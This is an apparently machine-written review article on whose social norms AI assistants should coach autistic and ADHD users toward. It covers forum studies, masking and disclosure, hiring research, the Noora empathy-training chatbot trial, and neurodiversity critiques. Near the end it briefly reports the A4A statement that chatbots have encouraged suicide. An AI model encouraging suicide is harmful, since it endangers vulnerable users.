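# Whose social norms should AI assistants coach autistic and ADHD users toward?

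## How autistic and ADHD people use AI assistants for social advice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots built on large language models. Many autistic people and people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) use them for social advice, such as how to word an email, what a colleague meant by a remark, or whether to apologise after an argument. Any answer to such a question assumes some standard of good social behaviour, and people disagree about which standard an assistant should use. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about facts, such as what causes friction between autistic and non-autistic people and how much it harms someone to hide their natural behaviour.

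The running example is an invented case. In a team meeting, a manager quotes a wrong sales figure. An employee says in front of everyone that the figure is wrong and gives the right one. Afterwards, the manager sends the employee a short message saying to show some humility next time. The employee describes the meeting to an AI assistant and asks what to do.

Suppose the employee is autistic. Autistic people often speak more directly than those around them expect, take words literally and miss hints. An employee who takes "show some humility" literally may look through the exchange for a boast, find none, and conclude that the manager is being unfair or has misremembered.

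An employee with ADHD can get the same message from the manager for a different reason. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), in which language models play students with ADHD, gives its most strongly affected character the habits of interrupting, responding impulsively, struggling to wait for a turn and forgetting appointments. Leaving messages unanswered is a similar habit. *Understood* (2025) tested a mixed-reality conversation aid for adults with ADHD partly by counting pauses and off-topic replies. An employee with ADHD may know to correct a manager in private but speak before they can apply that knowledge, so repeating the rule would not help much.

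Autistic and ADHD people are neurodivergent, meaning that their minds work differently from the majority's. People whose minds work like the majority's are neurotypical. The prevailing norms are the mostly unwritten rules of tone, politeness and deference that most people in a setting expect others to follow. These norms vary by setting, so a blunt correction that offends people in one office may go unnoticed in another.

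Masking means hiding neurodivergent traits or imitating neurotypical behaviour to fit in. *Chasing Shadows* (2026), a paper on how neurodivergent people track their own data, treats masking as a form of the impression management most people do, except that for neurodivergent people it is "rarely discretionary". Studies link frequent masking to depression, anxiety and burnout, so it matters whether an assistant encourages masking.

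The alternative to masking is often disclosure, which means telling someone that one is autistic or has ADHD. *Disclosure of Neurodivergence in Software Workplaces* (Newman, Snay and colleagues, 2025) reports that disclosure at work can bring benefits but can also lead to stigma and job insecurity, and that the outcome is hard to predict. In the *2026 Neurodiversity at Work Survey*, which the Harris Poll ran in the United States for the organisation Understood.org, 70% of neurodivergent employees worried that disclosure would count against them and 72% felt pressure to mask. Respondents classified themselves, and 31% of all adults chose "neurodivergent", so these figures describe a much wider group than people diagnosed with autism or ADHD. Telling an AI assistant carries less obvious risk, though it may change the advice the assistant gives.

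### What people ask for

The same survey found that 78% of neurodivergent employees use AI tools, compared with 59% of neurotypical employees. These figures cover all uses, including spreadsheets and job applications. The best starting point for social uses is *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, a study of online forums by Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024).

The researchers searched 61 neurodivergent communities on Reddit for posts, comments and replies that mentioned ChatGPT, AI or similar terms between November 2022 and January 2024. Most conditions yielded fewer than ten posts, so they narrowed the analysis to 27 communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, which held about 55,000 entries. Three researchers read 1,653 of these entries, by their account roughly 400 for each condition, and sorted them into 20 uses in five areas. The shares of these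 uses differed sharply between the autism and ADHD communities.

| Area of use | Share of autism entries | Share of ADHD entries |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal communication | 35% | 7% |
| Emotional well-being | 28% | 7% |
| Mental health support | 8% | 3% |
| Professional development and productivity | 8% | 26% |
| Learning | 7% | 12% |

Within interpersonal communication, about 40% of the autism entries concern getting the tone or intention of a message right, and 37% concern working out what happened in a social situation. In the rest, users describe the assistant as a translator between neurotypical and neurodivergent people, or use it to rehearse a hard conversation. One autistic user asked why people do things the user would never do, and came to understand their reasons. Another, after being bullied, wanted to know what makes someone behave that way. The questions can also be very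 broad. In Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues*, Andrew Begel, who studies neurodivergent workers, gives the example "How do I make friends at work?" He thinks ChatGPT is well suited to such questions in some ways and poorly suited in others.

The ADHD entries look different. Only 7% of the roughly 400 entries concern other people. Of those, 95% are about tone and intention, and almost none are requests to interpret what somebody did. One user with ADHD runs replies through ChatGPT during heavy discussions with friends to keep them clear and to the point. This would fit the idea that people with ADHD more often know the social rule but get the timing wrong. However, fewer than thirty entries are too few to draw a conclusion from.

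A later and larger study found a similar pattern among autistic users. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT by self-identified autistic users of Reddit, X and Tumblr, up to September 2025. Of the 239 benefits coded, 36% involved translating between autistic and neurotypical communication, the largest category. This figure is not directly comparable to Carik and colleagues' 35%, which is a share of forum entries rather than of coded benefits. Users translate in both directions, pasting in confusing messages to find the subtext and their own blunt drafts to have them softened.

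*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of stereotypes in AI advice, reports from earlier research that many autistic users see assistants as objective, supportive and free of judgement. In one of the experiments it reviews, participants with questions about workplace communication preferred a chatbot to a human adviser, citing its structured answers, earnest tone and convenience. The writer of one post collected by Ma and colleagues liked not having to mask, because the chatbot would not take offence at a matter-of-fact reply. The belief that assistants are objective deserves some suspicion, because their advice can depend on social values. Advice to apologise to a manager, for example, rests on a view about what employees owe managers, and a reader who thinks the source is neutral is less likely to notice it.

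Some users complain that AI assistants give "overly neurotypical" answers. Carik and colleagues list this among the main complaints, and later papers often cite them for it. However, the complaint is rare in their data. It makes up about a fifth of the "challenges" that users report, and challenges appear in about 8% of entries, so it appears in one or two entries in a hundred. Autistic users complained more than twice as often that the output did not sound like them. The quoted complaints also do not concern social advice. A user with ADHD found ChatGPT's answers "very neurotypical" because they failed to follow the user's train of thought and needed many rounds of prompting. This is weak evidence that assistants push people toward neurotypical manners. But the rarity of the complaint does not show that they don't, since people seldom object to a norm they take for fact. Finding out what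 assistants recommend requires audits that send controlled prompts and score the answers, such as *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026).

### Who is missing from the evidence

Forum studies have several weaknesses. Posters are anonymous, nobody checks their diagnoses, and a search for "ChatGPT" finds only people interested enough to write about it. Carik and colleagues add that none of their team is neurodivergent and that they paraphrased quotations to protect the posters, so the wording quoted above is not exactly the users' own. Their data also ends in January 2024. It shows fairly well what people wanted from assistants, but little about how the assistants of late 2026 would answer.

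The larger gap is in who gets studied. Ma and colleagues describe their sample as verbally fluent and comfortable with technology, and warn that it probably misses non-speaking people and those with higher support needs. Carik and colleagues studied four conditions, which did not include intellectual disability. Studies based on written accounts of people's social lives miss those who find such accounts hard to write, and these people may need quite different help.

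Carik and colleagues collected about 24,000 entries from ADHD communities and about 29,000 from autism communities, but people with ADHD are rarely discussed as users of social advice, compared with planning, summarising and getting started on tasks. *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (Giri, Brady and Marathe, 2026) is based on interviews with 23 neurodivergent adults, most of them autistic or with ADHD. They used chatbots to draft emails and mediate conflicts, in some cases by having the chatbot play a counsellor between the parties. *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* (Hall, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on 348 real conversations with a careers chatbot. Many of the chatbot's users had an ADHD diagnosis, often alongside autism, so it is hard to draw conclusions about ADHD alone. Most claims about "neurodivergent users"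 in this literature are based on autistic adults who write fluently, and extending them to anyone else is guesswork.

### Explaining, rewording and masking

"Social advice" covers at least three different things an assistant might do for the employee in the meeting case, and much of the argument about coaching goes wrong because people treat them as the same thing.

The assistant can explain a norm. It might write that in many workplaces people expect a junior colleague to raise a manager's mistake in private or put it as a question, that the manager probably felt embarrassed in front of the team, and that "humility" most likely refers to the manner of the correction, since nobody disputes the number. These are claims about other people, and they may well be wrong, because the assistant has heard only one side of the story and doesn't know the manager. If they are right, the employee has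 learned something new without yet agreeing to do anything. The assistant can also help a manager see that a blunt correction was meant to help the team.

The advice can change the wording of one message. The employee might write to the manager, "I should have raised the figure with you after the meeting. The correct number is in the attached sheet." Or the assistant might suggest a line for next time, such as "Could we double-check that figure?" Both versions keep the correction and change only how it is presented. The natural test is whether the message does what the employee wanted.

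The assistant can also tell the employee to hide a trait. It might advise them to stop correcting people in meetings, let others speak first, keep a pleasant face, make eye contact and nod. This advice covers how the person behaves in every meeting from now on. Following it takes constant self-monitoring, which people who mask say is what makes masking tiring. In this case the advice is also bad for the team, which may go on working from the wrong number next time.

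The research does not draw a consistent line between rewording and masking. One user in Ma and colleagues' collection wanted to tell a colleague, in effect, that three messages had got only a vague "later" while end users grew furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead on a fix. Ma and colleagues present the exchange as a way to keep one's professional standing "without the exhaustion of masking", but they later argue that using ChatGPT to adjust tone automates masking. Carik and colleagues similarly count help with tone, interpretation and rehearsal as signs of support for masking, and 12 of the 23 people Giri and colleagues interviewed themselves described AI as a masking tool.

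Both descriptions can be right, because rewording every message is different from rewording one. Another of Ma and colleagues' posters got good results from ChatGPT at first but ended up unable to send any email without it, which the poster called the "ultimate masking". Each of those emails, taken alone, may have hidden nothing important. It therefore seems fair to treat the softened note to the manager as rewording, and to start worrying if the employee can no longer write to the manager without help or if the softening removes the correction itself.

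### Four positions on the standard

Four views compete over what an assistant should aim at when it gives any of this advice.

- An assistant should teach the prevailing norms, because managers, colleagues and friends will judge the user by them whether or not the norms are fair.
- An assistant should put no pressure on anyone to appear neurotypical, because the demand to do so is itself the harm.
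- An assistant should ask both sides to adapt, because, on what the sociologist Damian Milton named the double empathy problem, autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other.
- An assistant should work toward whatever standard the user chooses, because the user has to live with the results.

Existing tools lean toward the first of these, according to *NeuroBridge* (2025), which faults most comparable projects for promoting adaptation to dominant norms. The paper describes a system built to teach neurotypical people about autistic communication. In the meeting case, people holding any of the four views could accept a careful explanation of what the manager probably meant. They would disagree about whether the employee owes the manager a softer note, and even more about whether the employee should speak up the next time a figure is wrong.

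## The case for teaching the prevailing social norms

A person can want assistants to teach the prevailing norms without admiring them, because the argument rests on the consequences for people who break them. The manager in the meeting case already has a view on how employees should correct their seniors, and may act on it at the next performance review whether or not the employee knows about it. If an assistant doesn't mention the rule out of respect for the employee's way of speaking, the manager becomes no more tolerant, and the employee will probably break the rule again. Most neurotypical people pick up rules like this without being told, so on this view, refusing to explain them to someone who missed them just leaves that person at a disadvantage.

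The strength of this argument depends on how much breaking the norms harms autistic people, whether they want to learn the norms, and whether teaching works. The evidence of harm is fairly good, although some of it suggests the problem lies with employers. The evidence that teaching works is weaker.

### What the norms cost autistic job seekers

In the United Kingdom, 36% of working-age people who reported autism as a long-term condition had a job in 2023/24, and 21% had a full-time job. These figures come from a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). *The employment of disabled people 2025* (2025), a government statistical release, puts the employment rate in spring 2025 at 52.8% for disabled people and 82.5% for non-disabled people. Some of the gap is due to age, because nearly half of the disabled people who report autism are 16 to 24, compared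 with 13% of all disabled people, and many people that age are still studying.

An American figure avoids this problem by counting study as well as work. *Two factors could help close the hiring gap for autistic job seekers* (2025), a Virginia Commonwealth University news release, reports that fewer than 60% of autistic people without an intellectual disability are in full-time work or post-secondary education. *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), a study of how autistic workers might use chatbots, cites earlier research in which up to 85 to 90% of autistic adults were unemployed or underemployed, but "underemployed" includes people who have jobs.

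Poor health, noisy workplaces and missing qualifications also keep people out of work, so these figures don't show that social norms are the reason. Studies of job interviews test this more directly, because the raters have little to judge except how a candidate comes across.

*Seeing is Disliking* (2023), a summary from CDCI, a disability centre at the University of Vermont, describes one such experiment by Christopher Whelpley and Cynthia May. Fifteen autistic and fifteen neurotypical students each gave a five-minute speech as if applying for their dream job. Then 151 other students watched the speeches on video and 158 read transcripts, without knowing who was autistic. Those who watched thought the two groups equally qualified but preferred to hire the neurotypical candidates. Those who read preferred the autistic candidates, so the autistic candidates' faces, voices and body language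 must have put the viewers off. This supports the claim that people are penalised for breaking norms, but it weakens the hope that an assistant can fix the problem with advice. Better wording would not have helped these candidates, and coaching their expressions and tone of voice would come very close to teaching them to mask.

Maras, Norris and colleagues (2020), in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, found a disadvantage in job interviews that advice could fix. They gave 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults a mock interview with ordinary open questions, such as how the candidate had handled a disagreement with a colleague. Four experienced recruiters, who did not know the diagnoses, read the transcripts and rated the autistic interviewees' answers 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.91 for the others. They also rated the autistic interviewees as less confident,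 less likeable, worse at communicating and harder to work with, but not significantly less competent or intelligent.

The recruiters most often suggested using examples, giving more specific detail and focusing on the question. An interviewer who asks about a difficulty at work usually wants to hear how the candidate dealt with it, but a candidate who takes the question literally may describe the difficulty and stop. Teaching the norms is easiest to justify in cases like this, because the rule is hidden, takes one sentence to explain, and may well lose a candidate the job if they miss it.

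Employers can also state the rule themselves. When 42 of the interviewees came back about six months later, Maras and colleagues split each question into explicit parts and handed out a printed copy. Everyone's answers improved, and the autistic interviewees' answers improved more. The remaining gap between the groups was still moderate but no longer statistically significant. The recruiters still found the autistic interviewees less likeable and harder to work with.

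Another option is to tell the interviewer about the diagnosis. In *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews* (2023), Norris, Prosser and colleagues showed videos of 14 autistic candidates to people with interviewing experience. Raters who knew the diagnosis gave higher scores on all nine scales. For likeability, they gave an average of 3.33, compared with 1.82 from raters who did not know. These gains look too large. The uninformed raters' scores came from an earlier study, and candidates' averages there go as low as 0, while the informed raters' averages go as high as 4.67. A single five-point scale cannot produce both. If the earlier scores ran from 0 to 4 and the later ones from 1 to 5, one point of every gain comes from the difference in numbering, and disclosure raised scores by only about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

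Whelpley and May later studied disclosure combined with training for the interviewer. VCU reports that 285 students and other adults watched neurodiversity training videos and rated mock interviews two weeks or two months later, knowing which candidates were autistic. They were as willing to hire the autistic candidates as the others, though they still rated the autistic candidates' social skills lower. In an earlier study by the same researchers, disclosure helped only when the interviewer had taken the training. None of these evaluators were professional recruiters.

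So the hiring penalty depends partly on what employers do, and in *Improving Autistic Experiences in the Workplace*, Nishith, O'Brien and Li (2025) argue for changing the workplace itself. Someone who favours teaching the norms can agree with all of this. But a candidate with an interview on Tuesday cannot choose the questions or find out whether the interviewer has had any training, and disclosure to an untrained interviewer is risky. The candidate can still prepare by learning what interviewers want to find out when they ask common questions.

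Evidence about life after hiring is weaker. The Kessler Foundation, an American disability charity, describes how people at work misread autistic communication styles, which affects teamwork and relations with supervisors. NEXT for AUTISM (2026) surveyed more than 400 autistic people with current or recent jobs and found that the direct manager mattered more to their success than workplace policy did. Its full report, *Inside the Autistic Workforce*, adds that even satisfied employees had often needed years of trial and adaptation to get there, in many cases with a significant personal toll. A plain explanation of the rules might have shortened those years. But the adapting itself may have caused the toll, in which case earlier lessons would have made it start sooner. The survey does not show which is true. For friendship and dating, the evidence comes mostly from experiments in which strangers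 quickly form worse impressions of autistic people.

### Demand for coaching and the shortage of coaches

Many autistic people want to know the rules. *It's the only thing I can trust* reviews research in which autistic workers name non-autistic social norms and unspoken meaning among their main difficulties at work. Forum users in Carik and colleagues' study often asked about the same things. When researchers at Stanford University recruited for the trial of a social coaching chatbot called Noora, 51 of 53 people said they wanted to improve their socialising. That figure is little evidence about autistic people in general, since the flyers attracted people interested in such a programme and the researchers excluded anyone who was not. Still, it would be hard to justify refusing to help the people who did ask.

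Human help is scarce. Drexel University's *Nearly 99 Percent of Autistic Adults Not Receiving Public Employment Services* estimates that 1.98 million American autistic adults who probably needed employment services between 2008 and 2016 did not get them from the two main public programmes. The data is old and employment services are broader than social coaching, but coaching is probably no easier to get. In Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), Lynn Koegel, the clinical professor who led the Noora trial, gives cost and access as the reasons for building the chatbot.

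### Learning a rule and using it

Before chatbots, social skills training was usually a course for a small group of autistic children or teenagers. Gates, Kang and Lerner (2017), in *Efficacy of group social skills interventions for youth with autism spectrum disorder*, pooled 19 randomised trials of such courses. Compared with no treatment, the courses improved overall social competence by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.51), a moderate effect.

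The result varied with who was reporting. Gates and colleagues found that the whole effect in the young people's own reports came from social knowledge. Participants said they had learned what skilled social behaviour is (g = 1.15), but the effect on social performance, or whether they said they actually behaved that way, was 0.28 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Other reviews are a little more encouraging about outcomes people care about. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for autism spectrum disorders?* summarises a review of five trials with 196 participants, in which friendship quality improved but depression did not change. Loneliness fell in the one trial that measured it. The reviewers saw a high risk of bias, partly because participants in such trials know whether they have taken the course. *The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity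 of Randomised Controlled Trials*, a review of courses for autistic adolescents, likewise notes that more than half of the findings rest on the adolescents' own reports immediately after the course. One trial in that review used assessors who did not know who had taken the course, and those who had taken it made more progress toward social goals that mattered to them.

The difference between knowing a rule and using it matters less for some requests to assistants, such as help with an email, because the user can ask for the rule and apply it straight away. In a meeting, the user has to remember the rule while listening, thinking about sales figures and deciding whether to speak. These trials studied autistic young people, so they cannot show whether practice would help an employee with ADHD who knows the rule but speaks too soon.

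### The Noora trial

Noora has users practise a behaviour as well as explaining it. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested it on 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. All could hold a 20-minute conversation, and at the start none gave replies the researchers considered empathetic more than 60% of the time. Fifteen used Noora for about four weeks while the other fifteen waited.

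In each exercise, Noora reads out a statement such as "My current job is too stressful." The user marks it as positive, neutral or negative and then types or speaks a reply. The language model GPT-4 grades the reply and explains the grade. A good reply sets off confetti, and a poor one brings up an example answer written by the research team. The team checked all roughly 330 opening statements in advance so that GPT-4 could not generate unsuitable ones. They asked users to do ten exercises a day, five days a week.

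To test whether the practice carried over to people, the researchers held a video call of about 20 minutes with each participant before the four weeks and again afterward. The caller, a specialist in special education or behaviour analysis, chatted informally and mentioned at least three pieces of bad news, such as waking up with a headache, and two pieces of good news. In 28 of the 30 final calls, the caller did not know the participant's group.

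| Group | Empathetic replies before | Empathetic replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Noora | 16.67% | 50.94% |
| Waitlist | 28.87% | 31.40% |

The difference in gains was statistically significant, and Koegel and colleagues describe the effect as medium to large, but there are several reasons to doubt its exact size. The Noora group started 12 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The first ten people assigned to Noora left the trial because of a software fault, and later recruits replaced them, which undermines the random assignment. The article reports an average gain of 37.67 points, but its before and after averages differ by 34.27. About a third of the participants improved only slightly. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole result, but with fifteen people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller.

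The percentages also depend on which replies were accepted. "Bummer" and "Oh no!" passed as replies to someone's terrible day, while "Uh huh" and "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" failed. Autism Answers Back's *Noora*, a blog post criticising the trial, objects that the researchers' own norms define empathy and that the model answers resemble mainstream American conversation. Koegel and colleagues reply that Noora accepts many different answers and so imposes no single correct one. The wording can vary, but every accepted answer has to express sympathy or interest in words.

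Some of the trial's data supports the critics. Participants could tell whether a statement was good or bad news 93% of the time, so most of them understood the situation but did not say what the graders expected. When one participant answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too.", Noora marked it wrong for shifting the focus. Two human checkers thought the reply was fine, though they agreed with Noora's grades 85% of the time. So Noora teaches a convention for showing concern. People who favour teaching the norms can accept this, because colleagues react to the convention, but they should not call it teaching empathy, as Stanford HAI's headline did.

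Autism Answers Back also objects that the trial trains only the autistic side of the conversation, and would prefer a version that teaches neurotypical people to recognise autistic forms of empathy. Koegel and colleagues discuss the double empathy problem and accept that many autistic people prefer accommodation to training. They reply that others want the training, citing the 51 of 53 who said so and the 20 autistic people who tried Noora beforehand and suggested changes. This is a good answer to the charge that they impose the training on people, at least for the adults, but it does not explain why neurotypical people get no training.

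The most serious gap is that the researchers did not ask about loneliness or masking or, as they acknowledge, follow effects on jobs or relationships. A short questionnaire on confidence and anxiety in conversation gave mixed results. Of the fifteen Noora users, ten enjoyed the programme and fourteen would recommend it. Nobody reported an unintended effect, but the trial could easily have missed one because it did not measure masking. Koegel is a partner in an autism consultancy and edits the journal that published the trial, though according to the article she took no part in handling it.

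A second study, described by Dolan (2026) in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, tested Noora with three autistic hospital interns. They started using it at staggered times so that the timing of each one's improvement could be compared with when they began practising. To test them, job coaches mentioned mistakes or stress in ordinary conversation at work. One intern went from about 50% empathetic replies to between 75% and 100%, and the other two also improved. Three people are too few to generalise from, and the study did not follow their later careers.

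A much larger trial is under way under the registration that the published trial cites, NCT05987774. According to the registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2023), the trial was recruiting, with 540 participants planned and the main data collection expected to finish in June 2027. That record dates from May 2024, but Stanford HAI was still inviting participants in August 2025. The plan includes a check one month after practice ends, which the published article does not report, and a module on "tactful responses", which is closer to the meeting case than sympathy for a headache is. The main outcome is again the percentage of replies that experts judge appropriate, so even a clear success would not show whether participants' lives improved.

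### What this view would advise after the meeting

An assistant following this view would first explain the rule the employee broke and what the manager probably meant by "humility". Because so much depends on the individual manager, the assistant should add that its explanation is a guess and ask how the manager has reacted to corrections before.

The assistant would then recommend sending the manager a softened note that keeps the right figure. In future meetings, it would suggest waiting until afterward to correct a number, unless the team is about to base a decision on it, in which case the employee could raise it as a question. An employee with ADHD may instead need something to do in the moment, such as typing the figure into a private message to the manager before speaking.

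The assistant would give this advice by default, without asking whether the employee wants to fit in. If the employee replied that the rule is silly, the assistant could agree and still recommend the message, because the manager will write the employee's next review.

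## The case against coaching people to appear neurotypical

Advice to send the manager a softened note rests on the assumption that the employee should be the one to change. The neurodiversity movement, which autistic people largely lead, rejects that assumption. It treats neurological difference as human variation that other people should accommodate, and many in it consider the demand to look neurotypical harmful in itself. The movement's founding arguments predate today's AI assistants and were aimed at parents and therapists, so some apply to an assistant better than others.

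### Sinclair and the social model of disability

The movement's best-known text, *Don't Mourn for Us* by the autistic activist Jim Sinclair (1993), began as a talk to parents at an autism conference in Toronto. Sinclair argued that autism colours every perception, thought and encounter, so nobody could remove it and leave the same person behind. On this view, a parent who wishes their child were not autistic is wishing for a different child. The argument is strong against trying to make someone non-autistic but weaker against rewording an email, since an employee can change how they correct a manager and remain the same person.

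Sinclair's point about communication is more relevant to assistants. Parents who get no response from an autistic child often conclude that the child cannot relate to people. Sinclair replied that they had wrongly assumed the child shared their system of signals, and asked them to translate and then check that the translation had worked. Sinclair added that autistic people who manage to function among non-autistic people do this all their lives. If so, an assistant that translates only what the autistic person says adds to the work of the person who already does most of the translating.

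Sinclair did think tragedy comes with autism, but saw its source as outside the autistic person: "your world has no place for us to be." This is close to the social model of disability, which holds that people are disabled less by their bodies or minds than by surroundings built for someone else. A flight of stairs keeps a wheelchair user out of a building, and the remedy is a ramp. *Who Tweets for the autistic community?* (Akbulut and Bird, 2025) reports that autistic self-advocacy groups took the model from the wider disability movement and concluded that society should include autistic people without requiring them to change how they think or behave.

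The social model of disability fits social norms less well than it fits stairs. A ramp hurts nobody, but a manager who is corrected in front of the team may really feel humiliated. Some social changes do work like a ramp, such as a team rule that anyone may flag a wrong number at any time. The same reasoning can also apply to ADHD. *The refusal to fit into boxes*, an interview study on ADHD and neurodiversity, describes neurodiversity as an alternative to approaches that focus on deficits.

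### Objections to therapies that reward looking normal

The movement's main target has been applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a family of therapies that try to change outward behaviour, often through rewards. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an American organisation run by autistic people, set out its objections in *For Whose Benefit?* (2021), a report on autism services. The report describes ABA's goal as making an autistic child look and act non-autistic. ASAN argues that ABA teaches children to hide their traits, takes time from more useful skills and trains them out of saying no. It also rejects gentler modern versions because they have the same goal.

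ASAN accepts some attempts to change behaviour, but it holds that a therapy needs a better reason for targeting a trait than that the trait is autistic or makes the person look different. In one of its examples, a person communicates through a speech device but also hits it as a form of stimming, the repetitive movement many autistic people use to calm themselves. If the person is distressed at being unable to use the device, ASAN accepts helping them find another stim, such as squeezing a toy, which serves their own goal and lets them keep stimming.

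The same rule works fairly well for social advice. "Make more eye contact" fails it if the only reason is that other people do. The candidate wants the job, so "Give the interviewer an example" passes, and ASAN says it does not object to job interview training, especially if non-autistic people get it too. On social skills more generally, ASAN objects to training people to "act neurotypical" but accepts neutral information that helps them interpret a situation and decide for themselves what to do. So an assistant could explain what the manager probably meant without violating ASAN's principles. A chatbot that marks replies right or wrong, as Noora does, is harder to reconcile with them, even when adults have signed up for it.

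### Masking as a response to stigma

Advocates of teaching neurotypical norms can answer that an adult who asks an assistant for help has chosen it, unlike a child in therapy. Pearson and Rose (2021) were not writing about AI, but *A Conceptual Analysis of Autistic Masking* gives opponents of coaching their best reply. They argue that masking is a predictable response to stigma and that calling it a choice is often misleading.

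Pearson and Rose start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of stigma as a mark that discredits a person in other people's eyes. People with such a mark try to hide it, or to limit the damage if others already know. Pearson and Rose cite research in which non-autistic people negatively rated 80% of the traits stereotypically associated with autism, and evidence that autistic people suffer more bullying and victimisation. Hiding the traits may reduce that treatment, but it is exhausting.

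Pearson and Rose then suggest that long practice can push masking out of awareness. Knowingly keeping up a performance takes a great deal of effort, and a person may cope by distancing themselves from it. About half of autistic people also struggle to identify their own emotions, which could keep them from noticing the strain until they reach breaking point. In *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens*, an autistic young adult called Isa describes something similar. She had always told herself when to look at people and when to look away, and only later found out that others don't.

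One objection is that everyone adapts at work. *Reclaiming selfhood*, a paper on how autistic people stop masking, accepts that neurotypical people also mask there, but argues that autistic masking conceals an identity across many areas of life and is often driven by stigma. Pearson and Rose more tentatively suggest that most people show a different side of themselves in each setting, while autistic people have to hide part of themselves. But they also cite a study in which autistic people could not distinguish masking from ordinary impression management.

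The evidence for the link with stigma is reasonable but limited. *The workplace masking experiences of autistic, non-autistic neurodivergent and neurotypical adults* reports that among 223 autistic adults, those who saw autism as more stigmatised also reported more masking. That fits the theory, although people who mask a lot may also become more alert to stigma. For ADHD, *A narrative review of stigma and masking in ADHD* proposes that both other people's prejudice and a person's own negative beliefs lead to masking, but notes that few studies have examined this. The claim about unconscious masking is the hardest to check because, as Pearson and Rose concede, researchers can learn about masking mostly from people who know they do it.

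### What follows for help on request

If the employee asks the assistant to make a blunt reply sound humbler, the request may, on Pearson and Rose's account, come from years of being punished for directness, and by now it may feel like a preference. That would weaken the usual justification for helping, which is that the user asked. An assistant that rewrites the message without comment gives the employee some protection today but doesn't address why they need it. If millions of people use assistants this way, colleagues may even come to expect messages without any bluntness, though that is speculation.

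Gupta and Buryi cite this argument in support of an instruction that forbids assistants to recommend imitating neurotypical behaviour. But the argument does not justify such a ban. Someone who avoids a dark street for fear of muggers is also responding to a threat, and few people would say that the decision isn't theirs. Refusing to help people mask would not reduce the stigma either. Pearson and Rose claim only that masking is not *necessarily* a conscious choice, and they concede that many people may see it as a workable social strategy.

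Their account does give an assistant good reason not to suggest masking unprompted, and not to assume that a user who asks for it wants nothing else. Before rewriting the reply, the assistant could ask what the employee expects to happen if they send it unchanged. The employee might name a real risk, such as a coming review. Or they might say that they always do this, in which case the assistant could ask whether they want to.

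### Tools that aim at normality

Technology researchers have made a similar complaint about the tools. Spiel, Hornecker and colleagues (2022), in *ADHD and Technology Research*, reviewed the field as neurodivergent readers and concluded that aims favouring "neuro-normative outcomes" largely shape the research. In other words, researchers tend to count a tool as successful when it makes users with ADHD behave more like everyone else, and pay less attention to tools that accommodate their differences.

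*Preliminary Results of a Scoping Review on Assistive Technologies for Adults* (2026) also cites Spiel and colleagues' finding that most of this research still focuses on children, which probably helps explain its aims. Parents and teachers usually decide what a child's device is for, and they have their own reasons to want a quieter classroom. An adult with ADHD might want the same reminder app for their own purposes, such as getting to a friend's birthday on time. Whether a tool reduces difference or accommodates it can therefore depend as much on who set the goal as on the design.

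Spiel and colleagues published their review before ChatGPT appeared, and it covers tools built for particular purposes. A general-purpose assistant can both soften a message and draft a complaint about an inaccessible office. If it is biased toward conformity, the bias lies in what it recommends when the user doesn't specify a goal.

Testing whether an assistant treats autistic and non-autistic users alike can miss bias, for reasons Bennett and Keyes (2019) explain in *What is the Point of Fairness?* As they describe it, a fairness test compares cases that differ only in disability, and the system is considered unfair if the outcomes differ. The usual remedy is more representative data. People can follow this procedure without questioning the standard that the system applies to everyone.

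Bennett and Keyes's main example is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Existing diagnoses miss many girls and children from ethnic minorities, so software trained on them would miss the same children. A fairness test would reveal this, and a broader dataset might fix it. But the software would still strengthen the authority of the people who diagnose autism, and the children would still face the consequences of the diagnosis, including therapies that Bennett and Keyes consider harmful.

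In the meeting case, an assistant might tell every employee who corrects a manager in public to apologise. The assistant would pass a test of equal treatment, even though this advice would go mostly to people who speak bluntly. Comparing outcomes is still useful for catching an assistant that gives one group worse advice, and Bennett and Keyes do not offer a replacement test that an auditor could run. They ask researchers to consider justice, meaning who holds power and how a technology affects the lives of the people it is used on, but two auditors could easily disagree about that.

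Bennett and Keyes also worry that computer vision for blind people can shift judgement away from its users, because people tend to defer to technology even when they have contrary information. The same worry applies to social advice. The employee was in the room and knows the manager, but may drop a better reading of their own if the assistant confidently explains what the manager felt.

### The A4A statement against AI in autism therapy

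Some autistic self-advocates want AI kept out of this work altogether. The board of Autistics for Autistics (A4A), a Canadian self-advocacy organisation, published a statement on 22 November 2026 that it describes as the first of its kind from an autistic-led group. A4A Ontario's *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026) condemns replacing human contact with AI as "at best a dystopian grift and at worst, evil."

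A4A's central example is therapy for children as young as three, in which an AI toy plays with the child while the therapist watches on monitors from another room. The board also cites chatbots that have encouraged suicide, and it rejects AI friendships and relationships in general because people need people. It admits that making friends and getting by at work are hard, and that retreating to a phone is tempting, but it distinguishes technology that helps autistic people find each other from technology that replaces human company.

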